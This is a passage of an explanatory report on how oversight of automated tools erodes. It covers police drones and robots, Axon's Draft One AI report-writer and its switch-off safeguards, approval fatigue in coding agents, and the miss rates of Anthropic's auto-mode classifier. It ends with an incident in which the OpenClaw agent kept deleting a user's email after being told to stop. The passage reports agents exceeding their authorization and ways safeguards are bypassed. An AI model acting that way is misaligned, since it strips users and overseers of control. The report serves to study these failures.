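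A person still decides whether to send a drone in Chula Vista's main program, and an officer still interprets the picture. In late 2024, New York still kept an observer on the roof during first-responder flights, although the FAA had waived that requirement. Pilots are moving from steering drones to supervising them, much as a user of an AI agent may go from directing each action to approving or observing. For now this frees up few pilots, because the FAA reviews police requests to let one person fly several drones case by case, according to Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders With New BVLOS, SGI and*. Chula Vista's weekday pilot works from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m., Monday to Thursday. If one pilot could supervise several drones, a department could fly far more without hiring anyone, and the approval would again depend on air safety.

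Police can also extend what a drone does by analyzing its video elsewhere. New York bans facial recognition software on its drones, but the 2023 version of the policy let detectives run a face search on a still from drone video.

### Minutes saved and calls cleared

Chula Vista reports that its drones reach a scene in 97 seconds on average. That figure covers only the calls where the drone arrived before officers, about two-thirds of missions, so it leaves out the slower flights. The 2025 Axios article gives a fairer comparison, in which drones average four to five minutes and officers six to nine, a difference that is still valuable when someone may have a gun.

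By May 2026 the department had counted 4,629 missions, nearly one in five, on which patrol officers did not need to respond. An early issue of City of Chula Vista's *Smart City News* gave a similar share, 21%, so the result seems stable. It suggests that drones save officers' time in a department that describes itself as the most understaffed in the region. But the count doesn't show how many of those calls would have brought an officer out without the drones. By making it easier to respond, drones can also lead police to respond to more things. Manis made this point about New York, where she thought drones let police pursue minor violations they would otherwise have left alone.

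The department also credits drones with a part in 4,138 arrests but doesn't estimate how many of these officers would have made without them. The evidence that drones help solve crimes is thin. In a critical presentation to a city body in Berkeley, CLJC compared how the rate at which San Francisco police solved different types of crime changed between 2023 and 2025. The rate rose by 10 percentage points for crimes where police used drones heavily and by 67 points for crimes where they used them little or not at all. This is weak evidence that drones do harm, because the two groups contained different crimes and a gain as large as 67 points may reflect small numbers or an odd measure. CLJC has better support for its claim that the evidence for fewer shootings and calmer encounters consists of single incidents, such as the man with the lighter.

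### Dallas sends a robot with explosives

American police drones generally carry no weapons, but small drones can drop tear gas, and The Marshall Project noted that police in Israel had used them to do so against Palestinians. New York's audit found that the police department had bought attachments that let a drone carry and drop small objects, at first to get flotation devices to swimmers in trouble. The department did not mention the attachments in its drone policy, and the inspector general concluded that it did not have to, because the POST Act deals with surveillance and dropping a float collects no data. By the same reasoning, the department could leave more dangerous payloads undisclosed, although its separate ban on weapons would still apply.

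Dallas had no such ban for its robots, nor any policy allowing them to deliver a bomb. Police departments buy bomb-disposal robots so that officers can stay away from bombs. In July 2016 a gunman killed five police officers in downtown Dallas and then held out inside a college building. After hours of negotiation, police fixed explosives to one of these robots, drove it near him by remote control and set them off, killing him.

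People controlled the robot throughout, so it gained no autonomy. During the emergency, commanders changed its task from protecting officers from explosives to killing a suspect. They may well have been right, since the man had already killed five people and sending officers in could have led to more deaths. But nobody had decided beforehand whether police could use a robot this way, so the commanders had no written limit to follow or break. Baltimore's detectives had similar freedom to choose which crimes they used cell-site simulators for, though they exercised it thousands of times and Dallas did so once.

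### San Francisco's two votes

A 2021 state law, AB 481, required San Francisco to write its policy in advance. *SF Board of Supervisors Reverses Ruling On Police Using Robots In Certain* (Symon, 2022) explains that the law requires California police agencies to list their military-style equipment and its uses. Agencies must also publish rules for the equipment and report on it every year to their elected local body, which votes on whether they have complied. San Francisco's police owned several robots, so the city had to decide how officers could use them.

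On November 29, 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use robots with potentially lethal force in extreme circumstances, to save lives. Police Chief William Scott called this "a last resort option" (San Francisco Police Department, *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots*, 2022). Opponents protested outside City Hall and warned about the militarization and automation of policing. On December 6, the supervisors voted unanimously to ban the practice (Associated Press, *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots patrol*, 2022).

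The first vote may have expanded police power less than it appeared to, because a department with no rule on the subject already has the freedom that Dallas used. AB 481 left the choice of rule to San Francisco but made the city put one in writing, where the public could object, before its police had used a robot to kill. The supervisors then banned lethal use "for now" and sent the question back to a committee, according to Associated Press' *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022).

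AB 481 also covers drones but usually attracts far less attention. In April 2026, Chula Vista's council unanimously approved a report listing 46 drones. Salazar called the number misleading because the police use only about seven for emergency calls and ten for tactical work. The rest are old models that the department no longer flies but must keep reporting until it gets rid of them.

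## AI that drafts police reports: a limited trial becomes ordinary use

Axon, the body-camera maker, sells Draft One, software that writes the first version of a police report from the camera's audio. It went on sale in April 2024 with a default setting that restricts it to minor incidents without an arrest. Oklahoma City started within that limit, while Fort Collins in Colorado never adopted the limit. Boulder began with shoplifting reports and expanded to every kind of crime within nine months. Until late 2025 the software kept no copy of its drafts, so nobody could check how much of a report was the officer's own work.

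### From recording to signed report

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how an officer generates a draft report. When the officer stops recording, the audio uploads automatically and software transcribes it. About five minutes later, the officer can request a draft by selecting one or more recordings, entering the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether police made an arrest, and choosing a length. A variant of the language model behind ChatGPT then turns the transcript into a first-person narrative.

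The model doesn't process the video, so it misses anything that nobody said. Axon advises officers to describe aloud what they see while they work, and the draft has bracketed placeholders where the transcript lacks information. The officer fills these in, corrects the text, and types their name under a statement that the report matches their memory and that they are willing to testify to it. They then submit the report or paste it into the department's records system.

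An AI-drafted report can mislead even when the transcript is accurate. Matthew Guariglia of EFF, the digital rights group, asked what happens when an officer shouts "drop the gun". The report might state that the suspect was armed instead of only recording what the officer said.

The tool now accepts more kinds of input than it did at first. In its launch announcement, carried by Police Magazine, Axon promised narratives drawn strictly from the body camera's transcript. By May 2026 officers could use any supported audio or video file, and departments could let them type or dictate extra details before the model wrote the draft. Departments can also allow drafts without a recording, in which case there is none to check the narrative against.

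### Which safeguards a department can switch off

Axon's guide describes seven safeguards, and most of them depend on the department's settings.

| Safeguard | What it does | The department's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders | Officer must fill in or delete each one before submitting | None listed |
| Signed statement | Officer vouches for the report's accuracy | May change the wording |
| Limit to minor incidents | Blocks drafts for felonies and arrests | On by default, may turn it off |
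| Planted errors | Adds absurd sentences that the officer must remove | Optional |
| Minimum change | Asks the officer to change 10% to 40% of the words | Optional, may make it only a recommendation |
| Disclosure in the text | Adds a header or footer about the use of AI | Optional, and officers can delete it |
| Keeping the first draft | Saves the model's text before any edits | Off by default |

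Officers can satisfy some of these safeguards without reading carefully. One of Axon's sample planted errors concerns a spy network of highly trained squirrels, which an officer can spot without checking the report against the recording. Deleting or moving words counts toward the minimum change. An officer can also sign without looking closely, just as a user can accept a coding agent's approval prompt.

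The limit to minor incidents depends on how the officer describes the incident. Axon points out that supervisors can use the audit log to find an officer who was refused a draft and then changed the incident type to get one. How often officers do this is unknown, and the log helps only if a supervisor reads it. Axon told police in Frederick, Colorado, that a bug had let officers get around the guardrails at least three times, according to emails that EFF obtained.

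### Departments that started small

Boulder is the clearest case of a department deciding to widen its use of Draft One, which it did in less than nine months. Police there began a pilot in January 2024 with lower-level crimes such as shoplifting and theft. That September, Police Chief Steve Redfearn told the city's police oversight panel that the county district attorney's office had asked the department to extend the pilot to all crimes, including felonies and violent ones (Boulder Reporting Lab, 2024). A policy adopted on September 19 also allowed Draft One for warrant affidavits, the sworn statements judges rely on to authorize searches and arrests.

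Redfearn said the department had seen no problems in its test cases. But the City of Boulder lists serious crimes, chaotic incidents and long interviews among the situations that may produce worse audio and therefore worse drafts. The expansion therefore extended the tool to cases where mistakes are more likely and have more serious consequences.

The other departments that set limits have a more mixed record:

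- **Fresno, California,** used the tool only for misdemeanors, and Police1 reported that it also excluded domestic violence and resisting arrest. In November 2024 the department planned to add felonies as soon as early 2025, according to KVPR's *AI is helping Fresno police officers write their reports* (2024). It still used Draft One that October, but whether it had added felonies by then is unclear.
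- **Oklahoma City** allowed no arrests, felonies or violent crimes, after local prosecutors advised caution, Fortune (2024) reported. There appears to be no public report that it has since lifted the limit.
- **Grover Beach, California,** excluded arrests for anything above a misdemeanor. It dropped the tool after a 90-day free trial, so its use never widened, according to New Times.
- **Hillsborough County, Florida,** let deputies use it on non-criminal calls, according to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay's *Hillsborough sheriff deputies can now use controversial Axon AI for some reports*. No later expansion is on record there either.

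Police in Lafayette, Indiana, and Fort Collins could use Draft One for any case from the start. "There's no limitation on what case they can and can't use it on," a Fort Collins sergeant said in 9News' *Fort Collins Police Department using AI to write crime reports*, when 70 officers were testing it. Duffy and Williams reported for CNN that the department later opened it to all its officers. This expansion added users, since there was little room to add new kinds of cases.

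One confirmed expansion and another planned are too few to say that limited trials usually widen. Other departments may also have changed a setting without drawing press coverage. The Boulder case does show that a department can widen its use easily, because the software already handles felony reports and an administrator only has to unblock them.

### The missing first drafts

In July 2025 EFF published an investigation based on user manuals, software settings, emails and other records from police departments. It found that Draft One did not keep the model's draft after an officer pasted it into a report and closed the window, and that nothing in the final report marked which sentences the model had written. An Axon product manager had told a roundtable that "we don't store the original draft and that's by design", because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for police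 and prosecutors.

Measuring how much officers change the draft requires both the draft and the signed report. With only the signed report, a department can't tell whether an officer carefully rewrote the draft or signed it unread. It also can't count the model's errors, because the signed report no longer contains the ones officers corrected, and the ones they missed look like the officers' own. If an officer's testimony contradicts the report, the officer can blame the software, and no record would show whether the software was at fault. The software does compare the two texts when a department requires a minimum change, but the log entries that Axon describes don't include the result.

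Some departments could not list the reports that involved AI. Lafayette told EFF that such reports were "not searchable". The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, put a disclosure in each one, so it could find them with a keyword search. The search found more than 3,000 from about four months. When Frederick police had the same problem as Lafayette, Axon said that no filter existed, then supplied the list from its internal tracking. The 2026 guide describes an improvement, a usage report that covers all of a department's users.

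Axon replied that Draft One follows long-standing police practice, in which departments save only the final, approved report and officers are fully responsible for it, according to Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*. Another Axon official compared the tool to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a document. Axon is right about past practice, but the officer who was at the scene writes every version in a word processor, whereas software writes the first draft of a Draft One report. EFF argues that the software's draft and the officer's report should count as separate records.

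### Minutes saved and minutes spent checking

Axon advertises savings of up to an hour of paperwork per shift. One Fort Collins officer told CNN that a 45-minute report now took him ten. Redfearn estimated the saving at about 30 minutes per report, and Fresno officers estimated up to 20 or 30, though their department had not formally analyzed it. Axon's total of 2.2 million minutes saved over more than 100,000 reports averages roughly 22 minutes each.

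The first independent, peer-reviewed study of Draft One found that reports written with it took as long as others, KVPR reported. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, and his colleagues examined more than 700 reports that police in Manchester, New Hampshire, produced over a year. Adams warned against relying too heavily on a result from one agency, but two trials elsewhere had similar results. Anchorage, Alaska, ended a three-month trial because reviewing the drafts used up much of the time gained, EFF recounted. An officer in Grover Beach saved five to ten minutes on reports that take two to three hours, too little to justify $65 per officer per month.

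The Manchester study is better evidence than officers' estimates because it compared reports written with and without the tool. It can't rule out time savings in a department that uses the software differently. A large time saving would also be hard to interpret, since some of it might come from officers barely checking the drafts, and a department that has no copies of the AI drafts couldn't tell whether it did.

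Axon also ran a blind comparison of quality, in which 24 experts scored 120 narratives, some written with Draft One and some without. They used five scales, none of which measured whether the narrative was true. The two sets of narratives scored the same on comprehensiveness, neutrality and objectivity. Those written with Draft One scored higher on terminology and used fewer incriminating words such as "assaulted" and "fled".

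### The King County refusal

Prosecutors read police reports to decide whom to charge, so they have influence over how police write those reports. Boulder's prosecutors used that influence to widen the tool's scope, while prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, used it to keep the tool out.

On September 25, 2024, Daniel Clark, a senior prosecutor there, told local police chiefs that the office would not accept any narrative produced with the help of AI. His memo, which GeekWire obtained through a records request, described an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI-Generated Police Reports* (2025) calls the office the first in the country to publicly announce such a refusal. Clark left room to change the policy, saying the office hoped such reports would soon become reliable.

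The office can reject only the AI reports it recognizes, and officers can produce them without Draft One. The practice can therefore begin without a purchase, a trial or a vote. An August 2024 complaint accused a Seattle police sergeant of using ChatGPT, Grammarly and other tools to help write internal reports. The sergeant admitted using AI but denied entering sensitive information, according to Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025). The department had warned officers about unsecured tools but had no AI policy, and the city's police watchdog, the Seattle Office of Police Accountability, urged it to write one. Its letter (2025) noted that many chiefs at a 2024 conference worried about officers who had started using AI for reports and statements of probable cause.

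Other prosecutors have been less strict. Jones (2026), in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*, found that a small but growing number of departments in the state were using AI, while the Wayne County prosecutor urged caution.

### The California and Utah laws

Utah was one of two states that passed laws on AI-drafted police reports in 2025. Its SB 180 requires a disclaimer on any report that AI wrote in whole or in part, and the officer must certify that they checked the report for accuracy, according to EFF. Readers can tell from the disclaimer that a model was involved, but not which parts it wrote.

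California's SB 524, signed on October 10, 2025, and in force since January 1, 2026, goes further. Each page of the report must disclose the use of AI, according to KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025). Departments must keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report, along with an audit trail that identifies the source recording. They must also adopt a policy on AI reports, according to LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025). Vendors may not sell or share the information police give them.

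The original bill would also have required departments to keep every intermediate version, but a police lobbying group helped get that requirement removed. The removal has little effect on measuring how much officers change the drafts, because the first and final versions are enough.

Draft One, as EFF described it in July 2025, could not have complied with the California law. Axon then built a setting that retains the first draft, scheduled it for December 2025 and said that it supported new legislation. This is good evidence that record-keeping rules can change a product. But the setting is off unless a department turns it on. A second setting deletes drafts along with the recordings they came from. Axon warns departments not to use it if they must keep reports longer than recordings, but a California department that overlooked the warning could break the law.

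Little is known about what departments have done since January 2026. Fresno said in October 2025 that it already had the audit trail and was working with Axon to store first drafts and print the disclosure on every page instead of only the first. No audit of compliance in California or Utah appears to have been published by December 2026. The software now has a setting that can meet California's rule on drafts, but it is not known how many departments have turned it on.

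Where a department keeps the draft, a defense lawyer can compare it with both the signed report and the transcript. The California Legislature defined a first draft as text produced "solely by AI", but officers can now give Draft One their own notes before it writes. Axon logs that an officer added notes but does not store the notes themselves, so if a draft contains a fact missing from the recording, the lawyer can't tell whether the officer supplied it or the model made it up.

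## Coding agents: how users come to approve less and allow more

A coding agent writes and tests software for its user. As it works, it changes files, runs commands on the user's computer and sends requests over the internet. Some of these actions leave no trace in the finished code, so the user can't review everything at the end the way an officer can read a whole Draft One report before signing it. Companies therefore built coding agents to show an approval prompt before risky actions. Users accept nearly all of these prompts, and many eventually turn them off. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, replaced prompts with an automatic check as the default for its individual and team subscribers.

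### Who decides what the agent may do

Anthropic's documentation describes several permission modes, which set the actions that Claude Code can take without asking. Users can combine these modes with rules and with a sandbox, so there are five main ways of handling an action:

- **A prompt.** In manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and the user accepts or refuses each one.
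- **An always-allow rule.** The user approves a type of command in advance, such as the one that runs a project's tests, and the agent no longer asks about it. Users can also write rules that forbid a command, and these apply in every mode.
- **A sandbox.** The software isolates the agent's commands from the rest of the computer and the network. This limits the damage a command can do, whoever approved it.
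- **A classifier.** In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that it judges to go beyond the request.
- **No checks.** In bypass mode, nearly every action runs immediately.

The user approves the agent's actions, so a user who switches from approval prompts to no checks is deciding to widen the agent's scope. A council vote is the same kind of decision, but here one person can make it in seconds without telling anyone. An always-allow rule is a smaller step that is easier to forget. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that such rules "silently widen the trusted surface", meaning that more and more actions run without review. A sandbox keeps the agent within fixed bounds only if someone has configured it correctly.

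### What changed as users gained experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the largest study of how people use these settings. The company analyzed millions of interactions with its models, using software that classifies conversations without staff reading them. To study experience, it grouped users who had signed up for Claude Code after September 19, 2025, by how many sessions they had completed.

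People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

The company also measured the length of each turn, meaning how long the agent worked before stopping. Between October 2025 and January 2026, turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was steady and did not jump with each new model, which suggested to Anthropic that better models were not the only cause. These longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. This may be because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, or because people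 returning from the holidays swapped hobby projects for narrower work tasks. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout, so the near-doubling applies to only about one turn in a thousand.

These figures come from one company and one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software. They also compare groups of users with different amounts of experience, so they don't show how a typical person changes. Anyone who signed up after September 19 and reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five sessions a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more autonomy from the start. Claude Code also started everyone in manual mode at the time, so some of the increase may come from people discovering a setting they would have chosen on their first day.

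Later figures suggest that users kept removing checks. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written an always-allow rule for shell commands (the text commands that control a computer) by June 2026, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Of these rules, 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed the agent to run any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. This figure isn't directly comparable with February's 20% to 40%, because a session can start in one mode and continue in another.

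### Lost oversight or changed oversight

The February study could mean that people stop supervising the agent once they are used to it. Anthropic favors the interpretation that experienced users supervise differently, watching the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. It cites the rise in interruptions as evidence. The technology site The Decoder gave less weight to that rise, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

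Experienced users interrupt the agent more often than new users do, so they have not all stopped watching it. But if watching had replaced approving, the users who auto-approve should also be the ones who interrupt. The published curves can't show whether they are, because each curve averages over all users with a given amount of experience. Some experienced users may interrupt often while others let the agent run unattended.

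Users' reasons for interrupting also only partly support the company's interpretation. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. "Excessive" may cover some actions that went too far, but none of the common reasons was mainly about preventing an unauthorized action, which is the purpose of an approval prompt.

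A turn also offers more chances to interrupt if the agent does more in it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that each prompt from a novice led to about five actions and each prompt from an expert to about 12. Expertise here means knowledge of the task's subject, not experience with Claude Code. But if turns grew in the same proportion as people gained experience with the product, interruptions per 100 actions fell slightly, from about 1 to 0.75.

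Among Anthropic's own employees, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People may have intervened less because the agent needed less correction, so fewer interruptions are not necessarily a bad sign.

A prompt also comes before the action, whereas an interruption may come after it. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. A late correction is therefore usually good enough, but it can't undo an irreversible action such as sending an email to a customer.

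The data fit a mix of both interpretations. Experienced users are clearly more likely to stop approving each action, and at least some of them still watch the agent. It is unknown how many have stopped both approving and watching. Anthropic nevertheless used its findings to argue that regulators should not require a human to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though the evidence on how people answer approval prompts partly supports it.

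### What developers say they check

Usage data don't record how much attention users pay, but researchers can ask about it in surveys. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents. They asked how carefully the developers reviewed agent-written code and how often they approved seven types of action "without close review".

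Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference is small enough to be chance, so careful code review is a poor guide to whether someone reviews actions carefully. Wu and colleagues suggest that code is easier to check because a reviewer can see which lines changed, while approving an action requires predicting its effect. However, developers who routinely inspected those line-by-line changes were stricter about several risky types of action, including destructive commands.

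The 61% figure may overstate the problem because it includes anyone who was lax about even one of the seven types. The highest rate for any single type was 36%, for using the internet and connected tools, and the rate for reading passwords and other sensitive files was 21%. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance can be sensible.

Wu and colleagues then checked whether developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated with other safeguards, such as restricting the agent's access or adding a human review of high-risk changes. They tested 110 combinations of activity and safeguard and found no significant link in any of them. Greater autonomy was associated with more approval without close review in 48 of 77 combinations. This is evidence against the idea that experienced users simply swap one form of control for another, but it is not decisive,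 because 57% of all respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Wu and colleagues leave it to later research whether these respondents are the same people who skim the prompts.

Developers who knew about the dangers were less strict. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after adjusting for how long and how often people had used agents. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. The others would have trouble reconstructing a mistake, as would the police departments that never looked at their plate reader searches.

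These findings all come from developers' self-reports at a single point in time, and the sample was not representative. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and discarded about two-thirds, many because respondents had answered implausibly fast.

A second study, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026), shows how the habit develops. It draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. A third (34%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent to save time.

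The same people were still wary of risk. About 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 62% would never let an agent have sensitive data. While the agent worked, 69% interrupted or redirected it, and 40% sometimes let it run with little monitoring. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and some did both, depending on the task and the deadline.

Salerno and colleagues warn tool makers against treating repeated approval as a preference. A developer who clicks "allow" 50 times may be tired or in a hurry. Software that learned from those clicks would create a standing permission that the user never decided to grant.

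### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means that people who face many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of prompts, and the company's August article gives 97%. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove fatigue, because most prompts are for routine commands that users should approve. Anthropic also reports, more tellingly, that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. People evidently do push back when the question interests them, although rejecting a plan often just means asking for changes.

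The best evidence of fatigue comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. With nothing of their own to lose, they may have been less careful than usual, so 13.6% is probably a poor estimate of how people behave at work. Low stakes are a less convincing explanation for the decline over the session.

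Prompts are also hard to judge because they usually show a command, not what it will do to the user's files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine, but a user who approves it allows whatever code the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems). Because the reports only cover cases of harm, they don't show how often automatic approval leads to it.

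People might do better if they set rules beforehand, when they have time to think. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

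The rule-writers blocked the least overreach, 20 percentage points less than people who approved each action and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then mostly approved the actions when asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

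Going by Yan's figures, people who had to approve every action seem to have stopped about 60% of the overreach, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Differences between the tasks may explain much of the gap. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and more than a third should have been refused. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many harmless ones. Approval prompts seem to work reasonably well when they are few and often matter, but coding agents produce many prompts that rarely matter.

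### A classifier in the user's place

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue with auto mode, which still reviews risky actions but no longer asks the user about most of them. Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, run without review, and so do most edits inside the project folder, which a developer can normally undo. Other actions go to a classifier that sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier's decision.

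The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons through the same information before deciding. If the model still blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier's instructions treat anything the agent chooses to do on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't permit the agent to delete a batch of them. Auto mode also suspends the broadest always-allow rules that users had granted for convenience, which would otherwise let commands skip the check.

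Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent had tried to do something dangerous its user had not authorized. The published percentages work out roughly as follows.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked, out of 10,000 | Overeager actions missed, out of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 850 (8.5%) | 3 (6.6%) |
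| Both stages | 40 (0.4%) | 9 (17%) |

The second stage thus prevents about 810 needless blocks but also lets through about six more of the 52 dangerous actions. With both stages, the classifier wrongly blocks one ordinary action in 250 and misses about one overeager action in six. The first rate is fairly reliable, but the second is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

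The number of dangerous actions that get through in daily use also depends on how often agents attempt them, which the two rates don't measure. If one action in 1,000 were overeager, 10,000 actions would include ten overeager ones, and the classifier would stop about eight and miss about two. It would also block 40 ordinary actions, so most blocks would be mistakes even though it rarely blocks ordinary actions. If overeager actions were ten times as common, about 17 would get through.

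The 52 cases also exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterward. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but counted it as authorized by the user. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

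Anthropic concedes that whether 17% is acceptable depends on what the mode replaces. The mode is a large improvement for a user who had turned off all checks, but arguably a step backward for one who reads every prompt carefully. It therefore narrows the agent's scope for some users and widens it for others.

### From an option to the default

Auto mode began in 2026 as a research preview that Team customers could switch on, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On August 14 it became the default mode for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and later in the year for interactive sessions on every plan. People who had already chosen another default could keep it, and administrators can turn auto mode off. Sessions in organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health privacy law still start in manual mode.

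In this case the vendor, not the user, decided to widen the scope. Axon had shipped Draft One with a strict default that police departments could relax, whereas Anthropic relaxed its own default, which affected every user who had never changed the setting.

Anthropic justified the change with its experiment on paid testers, in which auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands they saw. Auto mode stopped 800 dangerous commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes work themselves, so the manual sessions may have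 involved riskier tasks.

An independent test was much less favorable. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the automatic checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. When requests were deliberately vague, the checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80%, respectively, of the actions that fell outside the intended scope. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 such actions, and when the researchers repeated the check on the same 24, it approved 10 in one run and 16 in another.

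Vague requests explain most of the failures. A request might be to delete old files from certain experiments without specifying whose, even though the test's answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added one statement of scope to each request and reran the checkers on those recorded actions. The miss rate fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and 20% to 26% for Codex, and the checkers blocked fewer legitimate actions. Real users won't always write such complete statements, but the result suggests the wording of a request matters more than which company's checker reviews it. Incomplete wording caused a similar problem in Denmark's DNA law.

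A limit that a user states in conversation is less reliable than one written as a rule. If a user types "don't push", meaning that the agent shouldn't upload its changes to a shared copy of the code, auto mode treats this as a reason to block uploads. But its classifier finds the instruction by rereading the conversation, and the instruction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. For a firm limit, Anthropic tells users to write a rule that forbids the command.

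## AI agents that act beyond their instructions or keep access they no longer need

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an AI agent to her email and told it to confirm with her before acting. The agent, OpenClaw, began deleting her messages without asking. She told it to stop, but it kept going, and she couldn't halt it from her phone. She wrote on X that she had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it "like I was defusing a bomb".

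According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue said that the agent lost her instruction to seek approval when the software shortened the session to save space, a step called compaction. Her real inbox was too large for the safeguard, according to Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*. Goldman (2026) reported that the same setup had worked for weeks in a test inbox. That inbox was probably too small to require compaction, so the tests did not expose the weakness. Claude Code can also lose typed instructions during compaction.

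Reports differ on how much email the agent deleted. Goldman wrote that it deleted the entire inbox, Wang and colleagues put the loss at more than 200 emails, and the incident database records only an attempt to delete them. All of these accounts depend on Yue's own posts, which included screenshots of her pleading with the agent to stop (Krebs on Security, 2026).

This is a clear case of widening by the system, since there was no attacker and the user had explicitly reserved the decision for herself. Yue called it a "rookie mistake", and she had relied on a typed instruction while giving the agent the technical ability to delete everything, but that doesn't mean she authorized the deletions. Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, discussed the case at a trade show in Barcelona that March. She wants companies to have to show what went wrong and who was responsible,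 instead of saying "the algorithm did it".

### Writing down what the user allowed

AuthorizationBench, a test that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, is based on 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had asked. For each case, the researchers wrote an "authorization contract" containing the user's instruction, the criteria for having finished the task, and the specific actions that would exceed the instruction.

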